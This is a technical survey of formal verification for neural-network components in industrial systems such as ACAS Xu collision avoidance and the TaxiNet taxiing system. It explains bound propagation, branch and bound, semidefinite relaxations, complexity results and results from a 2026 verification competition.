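# Formal verification of neural-network components in industrial systems: abstraction and compositional analysis

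## Neural networks as parts of industrial systems, and what verifying one means

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as required for every input in a stated range. Engineers first developed it for ordinary software and digital circuits. Researchers have since extended it to neural networks, because trained networks have begun to take over individual tasks in aircraft, vehicles, power grids and particle accelerators. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets by fitting the function to example data. A neural-network component is a trained network that does one job in a larger engineered system.

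The jobs vary a good deal. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes work at the European particle-physics laboratory on networks that imitate the optimising controller of a cooling tower, steer a beamline or estimate parameters of radiation monitors. In a power grid, a network can predict the solution of the optimisation problem that sets each generator's output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes such networks among the test problems of the field's annual contest. The task is to determine whether their predictions can break limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, by more than a set tolerance.

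Engineers usually gain confidence in a component by testing it, but each test checks only one input. Julian (2019) notes in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulations cover a finite number of encounters between aircraft, so they cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all of them. With conventional software, engineers also measure how much of the program's structure their tests exercise, since an unexercised branch may hide unintended behaviour. Cofer (2023), in the Collins Aerospace talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that for neural networks, full coverage is too easy to reach and cannot detect unintended behaviour. Almost every input runs through the same multiplications and additions, so a handful of tests exercise the whole program but show little about how the network behaves on other inputs.

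A proof covers every input in a set, including those between test points, where wrong answers can go undetected however fine the test grid is. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) tested an aircraft collision-avoidance network on a grid of 2,662,704 inputs. They then took regions around groups of those inputs and used a solver to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in a region. One region contains the infinitely many inputs within a distance of 0.28 from a chosen centre, where distance is the sum of the differences across the five scaled input variables.

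Even a proof about the network may not show that the engineers' requirements are met, because those requirements apply to the whole machine. Fink and colleagues give the example of a plant whose temperature must never exceed 60°C. A network that sets a fan speed does not output the temperature, which depends on the fan speed, the heat load and the physics of the plant over the following minutes. A proof about the temperature must account for all of these.

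### Three systems

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The family's decision logic is a large numeric table, which a set of 45 neural networks can replace in ACAS Xu. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the own aircraft, and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Researchers usually check ten requirements.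 One of them, as described in the documentation of the verification toolkit DNNV, is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft.

TaxiNet is an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centreline of an airport taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes it in detail. Its learned part is a 24-layer perception network, which estimates physical quantities from images or other sensor data. The network takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error, the angle in degrees between its direction and the centreline. A conventional controller with no learned part reads the two estimates and steers straight, left or right.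 After the aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. The industrial partner supplied two requirements. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, which would put it off the taxiway, and its heading must never deviate by more than 35 degrees, beyond which it would be hard to manoeuvre back. Both requirements concern the aircraft's true position and heading, not the network's estimates of them.

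The Collins Aerospace estimator predicts remaining useful life, the time a mechanical part such as a bearing has left. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, implement it as a convolutional network, whose layers slide the same small filters along the data. The input is a window of sensor readings over successive time steps, 400 to 800 numbers in the versions that Ladner and colleagues list, and the output is a single number. Maintenance planners on the ground use the estimate, according to *IPC Project ForMuLA* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The estimator's requirements include stability, which means that a small disturbance of the readings must not change the estimate much, and monotonicity, which means, roughly, that readings pointing to more wear must not lengthen the estimated life. Other requirements have an "if-then" form. If the readings are in certain ranges,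 the estimate must fall within a certain range.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry:

h(x) = σ(Wx + b)

The network f passes each layer's result to the next, so that f(x) = hₘ(… h₂(h₁(x)) …). Each entry in a layer's result is the value of one neuron. The last layer often omits σ. In verified networks, the most common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Verification is difficult because every ReLU adds a kink at zero. Without σ, the network would reduce to a single matrix multiplication and be easy to verify.

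A network small enough to check by hand has one input x, two hidden neurons with values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their sum as output. It computes the absolute value of x.

A property consists of a set X of allowed inputs, a set Y of permitted outputs, and the claim that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the small network, let X be the numbers from −1 to 1 and let Y be the numbers up to 0.5. Tests at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 pass, but the property is false because the input 0.8 gives the output 0.8. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is called a counterexample.

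A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that no input in X produces an output that breaks the property, or to find such an input, called a counterexample. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues run, the file that encodes a property describes what would count as a counterexample. If the verifier proves that no input fits the description, the property holds. If it finds an input that fits, it returns that input, and anyone can check the result by running the network on it. If time runs out first, the question stays open.

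For the ACAS Xu requirement above, X is a box that gives each of the five inputs a range, chosen so that the ranges together describe an intruder ahead and closing. Y contains all lists of five scores in which some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". The same form can express questions that look different. Fink and colleagues describe an engineer who wants to know whether the cooling-tower network can ever command a fan speed within some operating range. The engineer states the opposite as the property, that the speed lies outside the range for every input, and hopes for a counterexample.

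Some requirements compare two runs of the same network, for instance that a larger input always produces a larger output. These are harder to express directly with a single pair of X and Y. Ladner and colleagues note that the standard file format for properties could not express several runs of one network until its second version, released in 2026.

Much of the research literature concerns local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. If x₀ is the given input and ε is the largest allowed change, X is the set of all x in which no entry differs from x₀ by more than ε. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, Y is the set of outputs that yield the same class as f(x₀). For an estimator such as the one for remaining life, Y is an interval around f(x₀). Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu suggest that a weaker property might be enough for a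 network that reads traffic lights, one that rules out reading a red light as green but tolerates reading a green light as yellow.

Local robustness is popular partly because it requires no knowledge of the application beyond x₀ and ε. But a proof around one sensor reading covers only readings inside the box, and the requirement that engineers write down usually contains no x₀. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wanted the remaining-life estimator to be stable over all operating conditions. They replaced this requirement with a set of local properties around the points of the test dataset, which they regard as representative, and left bounds on the error of this substitution to future work. A verifier can therefore prove stability near those points, but extending the result to all flights depends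 on how representative the dataset is.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one at worst leaves a property undecided. The competition's scoring reflects this by giving 10 points for a correct result, none for a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect result.

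Most verifiers construct proofs using an over-approximation, a simpler description that includes every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. In the small network, with x between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron has a value between 0 and 1. If a verifier records only these two ranges and ignores that both neurons depend on the same x, it computes a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. The true range is 0 to 1, because the two neurons are never positive together. The wider range is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5, but not that it never exceeds 1.5, which is also true, because the range includes values such as 1.8 that no input produces.

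A verifier that stops at this point is sound but incomplete, which is how Fink and colleagues classify methods that pass a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. To become complete, it has to remove the impossible behaviours, for instance by treating positive and negative x as separate cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the description of PyRAT, a French verifier that combines both steps. PyRAT's developers state that its output bounds are always a sound over-approximation and that for ReLU networks it reaches a definite answer given enough time, although this can take very long.

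### Contracts, and why pixels are a problem

All the properties so far are static, meaning that they relate one input to one output. The 8-metre requirement for TaxiNet is different because each command changes the next camera image. Engineers call this a closed loop, in which a controller and a machine affect each other over time. Proving a property of a closed loop requires reasoning about sequences of states, and one way to keep that manageable is to divide the system into parts and attach a contract to each.

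A contract is a claim that a component's behaviour satisfies a guarantee whenever its inputs satisfy an assumption. It is written as a triple ⟨A, M, G⟩, where A is the assumption, M the component and G the guarantee. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. If ⟨A, M₁, G⟩ is true, and a second component M₂ satisfies A with no assumption of its own, written ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then the two components together satisfy G. This makes it unnecessary to analyse the combined system, which may have far too many states.

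For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M₂ the camera and the perception network. G is the pair of requirements, 8 metres and 35 degrees. A must limit the error in the estimates. A simple candidate would be that the estimated distance is always within some number of metres of the true distance. The contract for M₁ is within reach of conventional verification, which handles systems like a controller with a few rules and a model of a rolling aircraft. The contract for M₂ is that, for every true position s and every image the camera could deliver at s, the network's estimate satisfies A.

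To check this with a verifier, someone has to write down the set X of images that the camera could deliver at s. An image depends on both s and the surroundings e: the light, the weather, shadows, worn paint, dirt on the lens. One can write X = {Camera(s, e) : e in E}, where E contains all possible surroundings, but there is no formula for Camera and no list of the elements of E. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues call these influences "difficult, if not impossible, to model precisely". Enumerating all possible pictures is also infeasible, because a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million entries with 256 possible values each. That gives 256 to the power of 1.8 million pictures, almost all of them meaningless noise.

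Local robustness, the obvious fallback, defines the input set as a box of pixel ranges around one real photograph. This box contains images that no camera would produce, and it excludes the same stretch of taxiway an hour later, when every pixel is darker by more than ε. On the output side, no fixed set Y of acceptable outputs can express the requirement, because whether an estimate is acceptable depends on the aircraft's true position, which the network has to estimate from the pixels. An estimate of 0 metres is correct when the aircraft is on the centreline, but could send it onto the grass when it is 7 metres away.

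Even with a perfect description of the images, no property of the pixels would mean "the aircraft stays on the taxiway". One bad estimate may do no harm if the next ones are good, but the aircraft may leave the taxiway after a run of mildly bad ones. The amount and order of error the system tolerates depend on the controller and the aircraft's motion, neither of which is part of the network. Developers also fit perception networks to labelled pictures rather than to a specification, so no one wrote such a requirement down before training. Cofer gives the same two reasons, size and requirements, for ranking perception networks as the hardest kind to verify. He is considerably more optimistic about networks with a few scalar inputs of known range.

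Researchers have tried to get around the missing set of images. One of the competition's test problems, which concerns an aircraft taxiing controller, replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. The combined network has four inputs. Two give the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can handle this set of inputs, but the proof covers only generated images, and the verifier cannot determine whether these include the images a real camera would produce. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose something more modest for a car that must stop at red lights. They would prove the perception network's contract only for regions around clusters of training images, and add a monitor that triggers a fail-safe action whenever an image falls outside those regions. The guarantee is then explicitly limited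 to the proven regions, although the monitor might trigger very often on real images.

### Two uses of abstraction, two of composition

Verification faces two obstacles. First, a large network takes too long to analyse, even when X and Y are clear. Second, the properties a verifier can prove about a network differ from what engineers require of the machine. Two general methods, abstraction and composition, apply to both obstacles, though what they achieve depends on where they are used. Abstraction replaces something complicated with something simpler that covers all its behaviour. Composition proves properties of the parts separately and combines the proofs.

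| | Inside the network | Between the network and the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Replace the network by a smaller one whose outputs provably cover those of the original | Replace the camera and the perception network by a simple description of the estimates they can produce |
| Composition | Cut the network between two layers, prove that the first part's values stay in some set, and prove the property for the second part from that set | Prove the requirement for the controller and the machine under an assumption about the estimates, then show that camera and network satisfy the assumption |

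Within the network, abstraction and compositional analysis leave X and Y unchanged and are used to settle the same query with less computation. If the method is sound, a proof for the smaller network, or for the parts in sequence, is also a proof for the original. At the system level, the query changes, and the result can be a statement about distance from the centreline in metres. That result holds only to the extent that the description of the estimates, or the assumption about them, is true of the real camera and network.

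ACAS Xu and TaxiNet need these remedies to different degrees. ACAS Xu's five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write the conditions of an encounter directly as X, and Julian can connect bounds on the network's outputs to a model of how the aircraft move. A faster verifier is therefore immediately useful for ACAS Xu. TaxiNet lacks an X to verify over, so a faster verifier would not be enough.

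## How a verifier bounds what a network can output

An input box like the one in the ACAS Xu property contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Instead, it computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit on every neuron's value that hold for all inputs in the box. Researchers call this bound propagation. It is a form of abstraction that simplifies the values in the network but leaves the network itself unchanged.

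A verifier usually reduces the property to the sign of one number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, treat the requirement as an extra output layer and try to prove that its output is always positive. In the ACAS Xu case, the number could be the score of "clear of conflict" minus the score of "strong left". When that difference is positive, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Bounding the difference directly works better than bounding the two scores separately, because both scores depend on the same earlier neurons.

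A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the main methods work and where they lose precision. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(y₁) and h₂ = ReLU(y₂)

o = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is o ≤ 2.5, which is true because the largest possible output is 2. The output o equals 2x₁ if y₁ and y₂ are both positive, the positive one if only one is, and 0 if neither is. None of these can exceed 2.

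### Intervals

The cheapest method stores two numbers per neuron. For a linear layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the limits on y are

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ is the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. To compute the lower limit, the rule multiplies each positive weight by the smallest value of its input and each negative weight by the largest. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU of the lower limit and ReLU of the upper limit.

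In the example, y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2, h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 2, and o between 0 and 4. These ranges are too wide to prove o ≤ 2.5 because, as with the absolute-value network, they do not account for the inputs the neurons share. An output of 4 would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

The loss compounds with depth, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) saw this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* when they divided networks between two graphics processors and fell back on intervals for some intermediate neurons. They compared the resulting output limits with those of a more precise method on digit-recognition networks of different depths. The two sets of limits agreed to seven decimal places for the shallowest network, but differed by up to 5.64 for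 the next and up to 792 for the deepest. All the limits were sound, but those for the deepest network were too wide to be very useful.

### Straight lines in place of ReLU

A more precise method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. That is easy for linear layers, so the difficulty lies in ReLU. Suppose a neuron's value before ReLU, y, lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves y unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the result is always 0. In both cases ReLU is linear over the whole range and no precision is lost. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u is undecided, and for it the verifier encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

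αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph over the range, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, uses such lines to express a limit on the output directly in terms of the inputs. To find an upper limit, it works backwards:

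1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Substitute the formula for y in terms of the previous layer and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain, which gives an expression of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c.
5. Compute the largest value of this expression over the input box. If the box has centre x₀ and extends by ε in each direction, that value is the expression at x₀ plus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

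A lower limit works the same way with the lines exchanged. In the example l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is y/2 + 1, and

o ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ in y₁ cancels the −x₂ in y₂, which does not happen in interval arithmetic. The upper bound falls from 4 to 3, which is closer to the true maximum of 2 but still too high to prove a bound of 2.5.

The verifier needs l and u for every undecided neuron before it can draw the lines. Starting with the first layer, it treats each neuron as the output and runs the same backward procedure. The added work consists entirely of matrix multiplications. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues reported computing limits for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth functions such as tanh, as long as two lines can enclose them. An earlier method, Fast-Lin,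 required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. Allowing different slopes improved the certified results by up to 26%.

### Tuning the slopes

The lower slope α is a free choice, and a bad one can be costly. A lower limit on o in the example takes the form

o ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂)

With both slopes at 1, the right-hand side is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while setting both to 0 gives the exact limit of 0. In a deeper network, the best slope for one neuron depends on the property and on the other slopes, so α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each one a little in the direction that raises the limit. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the result is sound even if the search stops early.

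Tuning does not lower the upper limit of 3 in the example, because that calculation uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the best α already gives the tightest possible limit for a layer if all that is known about its neurons is a separate range for each. The remaining error comes from the ranges, which allow combinations of values that no input produces.

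### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers push a geometric shape forwards through the network rather than pulling an expression backwards. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + e₁g₁ + … + eₖgₖ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the directions in which the shape extends. A linear layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope without any loss. In the example the pair (y₁, y₂) equals x₁(1, 1) + x₂(1, −1), a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), whereas intervals give the whole square around it. Precision is lost only at an undecided ReLU. There the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds a new coefficient for the gap. For the example, h₁ becomes y₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2, and h₂ becomes y₂/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2. The output is then x₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit equals CROWN's, and the lower limit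 is worse than the tuned one.

A star set has the same form, but its coefficients must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This lets the verifier enclose an undecided ReLU in a triangle, with the upper line above and both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ y below, so that o lies between 0 and 3. To find a limit, the verifier must now solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Star sets can also represent ReLU exactly. The verifier splits the set at y = 0, sets the neuron to zero in the piece where y is negative, leaves it unchanged in the other, and continues with both pieces.

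According to Ladner and colleagues, CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes, while NNV and nnenum use star sets. NNV starts with a coarse approximation and moves to more exact ones only if the property remains unproved. When a property is false, the exact analysis can return the full set of inputs that violate it, which gives an engineer more information than a single counterexample.

### Branch and bound

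None of the approximate methods above gives an upper limit lower than 3 in the example. To get below that, the verifier divides the problem into cases. It picks an undecided neuron and considers y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 separately. In each case ReLU is linear for that neuron, so the two enclosing lines are no longer needed. If the limits for a case prove the property, the case is closed. Otherwise the verifier splits it again on another neuron. This is branch and bound, and for o ≤ 2.5 it runs as follows:

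| Case | Upper limit on o as an expression | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| y₁ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | split on y₂ |
| y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | closed |
| y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | closed |

The three closed cases cover every input, and together they prove o ≤ 2, a tighter bound than o ≤ 2.5. Two undecided neurons have four combinations of signs, but the verifier needed only three cases because y₁ ≤ 0 closed without splitting on y₂. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so each additional neuron can double the work. Twenty undecided neurons allow about a million cases, and forty allow about a trillion.

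The verifier has fewer of these cases to examine when better limits let it close them early. The number also depends on the order in which it splits neurons. Wang and colleagues describe a common rule in which the verifier estimates how much each possible split would improve the limit, then picks the neuron with the largest estimate. In a refinement of this rule, it computes actual limits for a few of the best candidates before choosing.

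A verifier can instead split the input ranges, which works well with few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes with upper limits of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, again enough to prove o ≤ 2.5. But no finite number of such cuts would prove o ≤ 2 with these lines. The output reaches 2 at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y₂ changes sign, so y₂ remains undecided in any box around that corner. Splitting on neurons always ends, because a network has finitely many neurons.

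Bounds alone cannot show that a property is false, because a violation may exist only in the over-approximation. Many verifiers therefore first search for a counterexample by running the network on selected inputs. Branch and bound can also find one. Suppose the property were o ≤ 1.5. In the last case of the table, o equals 2x₁ and reaches its maximum at actual inputs such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Running the network on that input gives 2, which disproves the property.

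CROWN originally computed its limits over the whole input box and could not use the conditions that splitting on neurons adds, such as y₁ ≥ 0. In the last case of the table, this makes the lower limit on o too weak. The expression 2x₁ falls to −2 over the box, although y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 together imply x₁ ≥ 0. No undecided neuron is left to split, so the verifier could not improve the limit and would no longer be complete. Earlier verifiers avoided this by solving a linear program for every case, which is slow.

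Wang and colleagues solved the problem with a second set of adjustable parameters, β. Since y₁ and y₂ are not negative in this case, subtracting any positive multiple of them can only make the expression smaller, so the following is a valid lower limit for all β₁, β₂ ≥ 0:

o ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, everything cancels and the limit is 0, which is exact. The verifier tunes β together with α by gradient ascent. The calculation still consists of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once. Wang and colleagues found this up to a thousand times faster on their benchmarks than branch and bound with linear programs. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, came first in the 2026 competition. Its developers have since added cutting planes, which are extra linear conditions that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller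 networks, the tool can also use a general-purpose solver for problems with yes-or-no variables.

### What the worst case implies

Nobody has found a way to avoid the doubling altogether, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that nobody will. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed the early verifier Reluplex, argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when the input and output conditions are made up of linear inequalities. A problem is in the class NP if a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "yes" answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

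The claim is correct, but the original proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange identified them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and gave fuller repairs in an expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The first gap concerns membership in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed using a counterexample as the evidence and checking it by running the network. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and searching for a counterexample that matches the list is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. It also follows that if any counterexample exists, one exists with a manageable number of digits.

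The second gap is in the proof of hardness, which translates logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once is a standard NP-complete problem. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, 1 − a computes "not a", and

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

computes "a or b or c". The result is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. But the inputs can also take values in between. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true, so even a contradictory formula would appear satisfiable. The network must therefore also force its inputs to represent true or false. Katz and colleagues included a device for this, but Sälzer and Lange found that it still admitted inputs that correspond to no assignment. A later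 version by Katz and colleagues fixed this part, and Sälzer and Lange give another fix.

They also show that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and offsets are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

The result means that no complete verifier is likely to be fast on every network. But it concerns the worst case, and trained networks need not resemble networks built to encode logical puzzles. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs, far more than any computer could check. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite times of several hours for Reluplex, an early verifier, on a network of this size, so it must have ruled out almost all the combinations without checking each one.

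Even so, a network's size does not by itself determine how hard it is to verify. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, however many linear neurons the network contains. Over a given input box, every decided ReLU behaves like a linear neuron, so only the undecided ones count toward that bound. Their number depends on the network's weights and the size of the box. A large network may therefore be easy to verify for tiny changes around one input but infeasible to verify over a wide operating range. Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound becomes much less effective as the box grows, because more neurons become undecided and the lines enclosing each of them move further apart.

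Incomplete verifiers avoid the obstacle: CROWN without splitting always finishes in polynomial time.

### Tighter relaxations and their cost

Better limits close cases earlier, so it is tempting to replace the straight lines with something tighter. The example shows where the slack lies. The upper lines for h₁ and h₂ are valid over the whole square in which y₁ and y₂ range from −2 to 2, although only the diamond inside that square is reachable. A bound that has to hold only on the diamond can be lower:

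o ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2

This bound is the exact maximum, obtained without splitting. To find such bounds, a verifier has to analyze neurons jointly, and the number of relations between neurons grows much faster than the number of neurons.

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds a network's output by relaxing an exact description of each ReLU. The equation h = ReLU(y) is equivalent to three conditions: h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h(h − y) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which makes the problem hard. The method introduces a new variable for each product of two quantities in the network and arranges these variables in a matrix. Requiring the matrix to consist of true products would make the problem just as hard, so the method requires only that it be positive semidefinite. Every matrix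 of true products satisfies this weaker condition, and solvers can handle it.

The effect of the weaker condition is that inputs and neurons may behave like vectors instead of numbers. Products become dot products, and a quantity's value is its component along a fixed direction of length 1. The condition h(h − y) = 0 then implies that the value of h is at most half the sum of the value of y and the length of y. Adding the limits for h₁ and h₂ gives

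o ≤ x₁ + (length of y₁ + length of y₂)/2

The semidefinite relaxation treats x₁ and x₂ as vectors of length 1, which can be perpendicular. The lengths of their sum and difference then add up to 2√2, so the limit is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This proves o ≤ 2.5 without dividing the problem into cases. If x₁ and x₂ were numbers between −1 and 1, the two lengths would add up to at most 2, and the limit would be the exact maximum of 2. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons to show why the semidefinite relaxation is tighter than the linear one when several neurons interact. For a single neuron, the linear (triangle) relaxation is tighter.

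The size of the matrix makes this method computationally demanding. For an ACAS Xu network, the matrix has a row for each of the 300 neurons and five inputs, plus one for the constant 1. Because it is symmetric, it has about 47,000 separate variables, whereas α-CROWN has one adjustable slope per undecided neuron. A network of 10,000 neurons would need about 50 million variables. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, point out that the usual solvers' time per step grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the network makes each step take eight times as long. They study a still tighter version that also forbids negative entries in the matrix. The standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each.

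Replacing the large matrix with the product of two narrow ones reduces the computation, because the number of variables then grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On small random networks this usually reproduced the exact answer. But the solver can get stuck at a solution that only looks optimal, and its value is then not a sound limit. A separate check has to confirm the optimum. For now that check is itself a semidefinite problem of the original size, so certifying the tight limits still takes a lot of computation.

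In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) note that the usual approach to verifying a classifier solves one semidefinite problem for each wrong class the network might choose, which means 999 problems per image with 1,000 classes. They combine these into a single problem by adding variables that select the worst class, and they remove decided neurons to make the matrix smaller. They observe that semidefinite bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so the extra computation does not guarantee a useful result.

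For box-shaped input sets, dividing the computing time among many quick cases has often worked better than using it all on one slow relaxation. Wang and colleagues compared a semidefinite verifier with β-CROWN, which they stopped before it had resolved every case. β-CROWN still proved robustness for more inputs, in about a thousandth of the time. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite methods at around 10,000 neurons, whereas bound propagation can handle networks with millions.

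Separate ranges for each input are looser when the allowed changes form a ball, meaning that the sum of their squares is at most a fixed amount. A box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so it includes many impossible combinations. Chiu and colleagues address this by keeping CROWN's backward pass but deriving its bounding lines from a semidefinite relaxation of one layer at a time, over a shape that fits the layer's true geometry more closely than a box. They replace the computationally demanding matrix condition with a simpler one that implies it, so the limits stay sound but are somewhat looser. On five image-classification networks, the share of test images proved robust rose by 17% to 57.5% compared with the best earlier methods, and branch and bound increased the gain further.

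## How large a network can be verified directly

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. In the field's annual competition in 2026, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, resolved every query about a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 queries unresolved for two networks with about 70,000 parameters each. The difference comes mostly from the properties being checked and the kinds of function inside the networks.

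### What the competition measures

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Each verifier's team could choose a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor (GPU), one with a 16 GB GPU, or one with 64 processor cores and no GPU. Ten verifiers ran on the 24 GB machine. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier settles it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample in time. Whoever proposes a set of queries also chooses their time limits, which are supposed to total at most six hours. Each ACAS Xu query, for example, gets 116 seconds.

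The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. It does not use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. It still settled 1,551 queries, or 46%, so at least that many do not need branch and bound.

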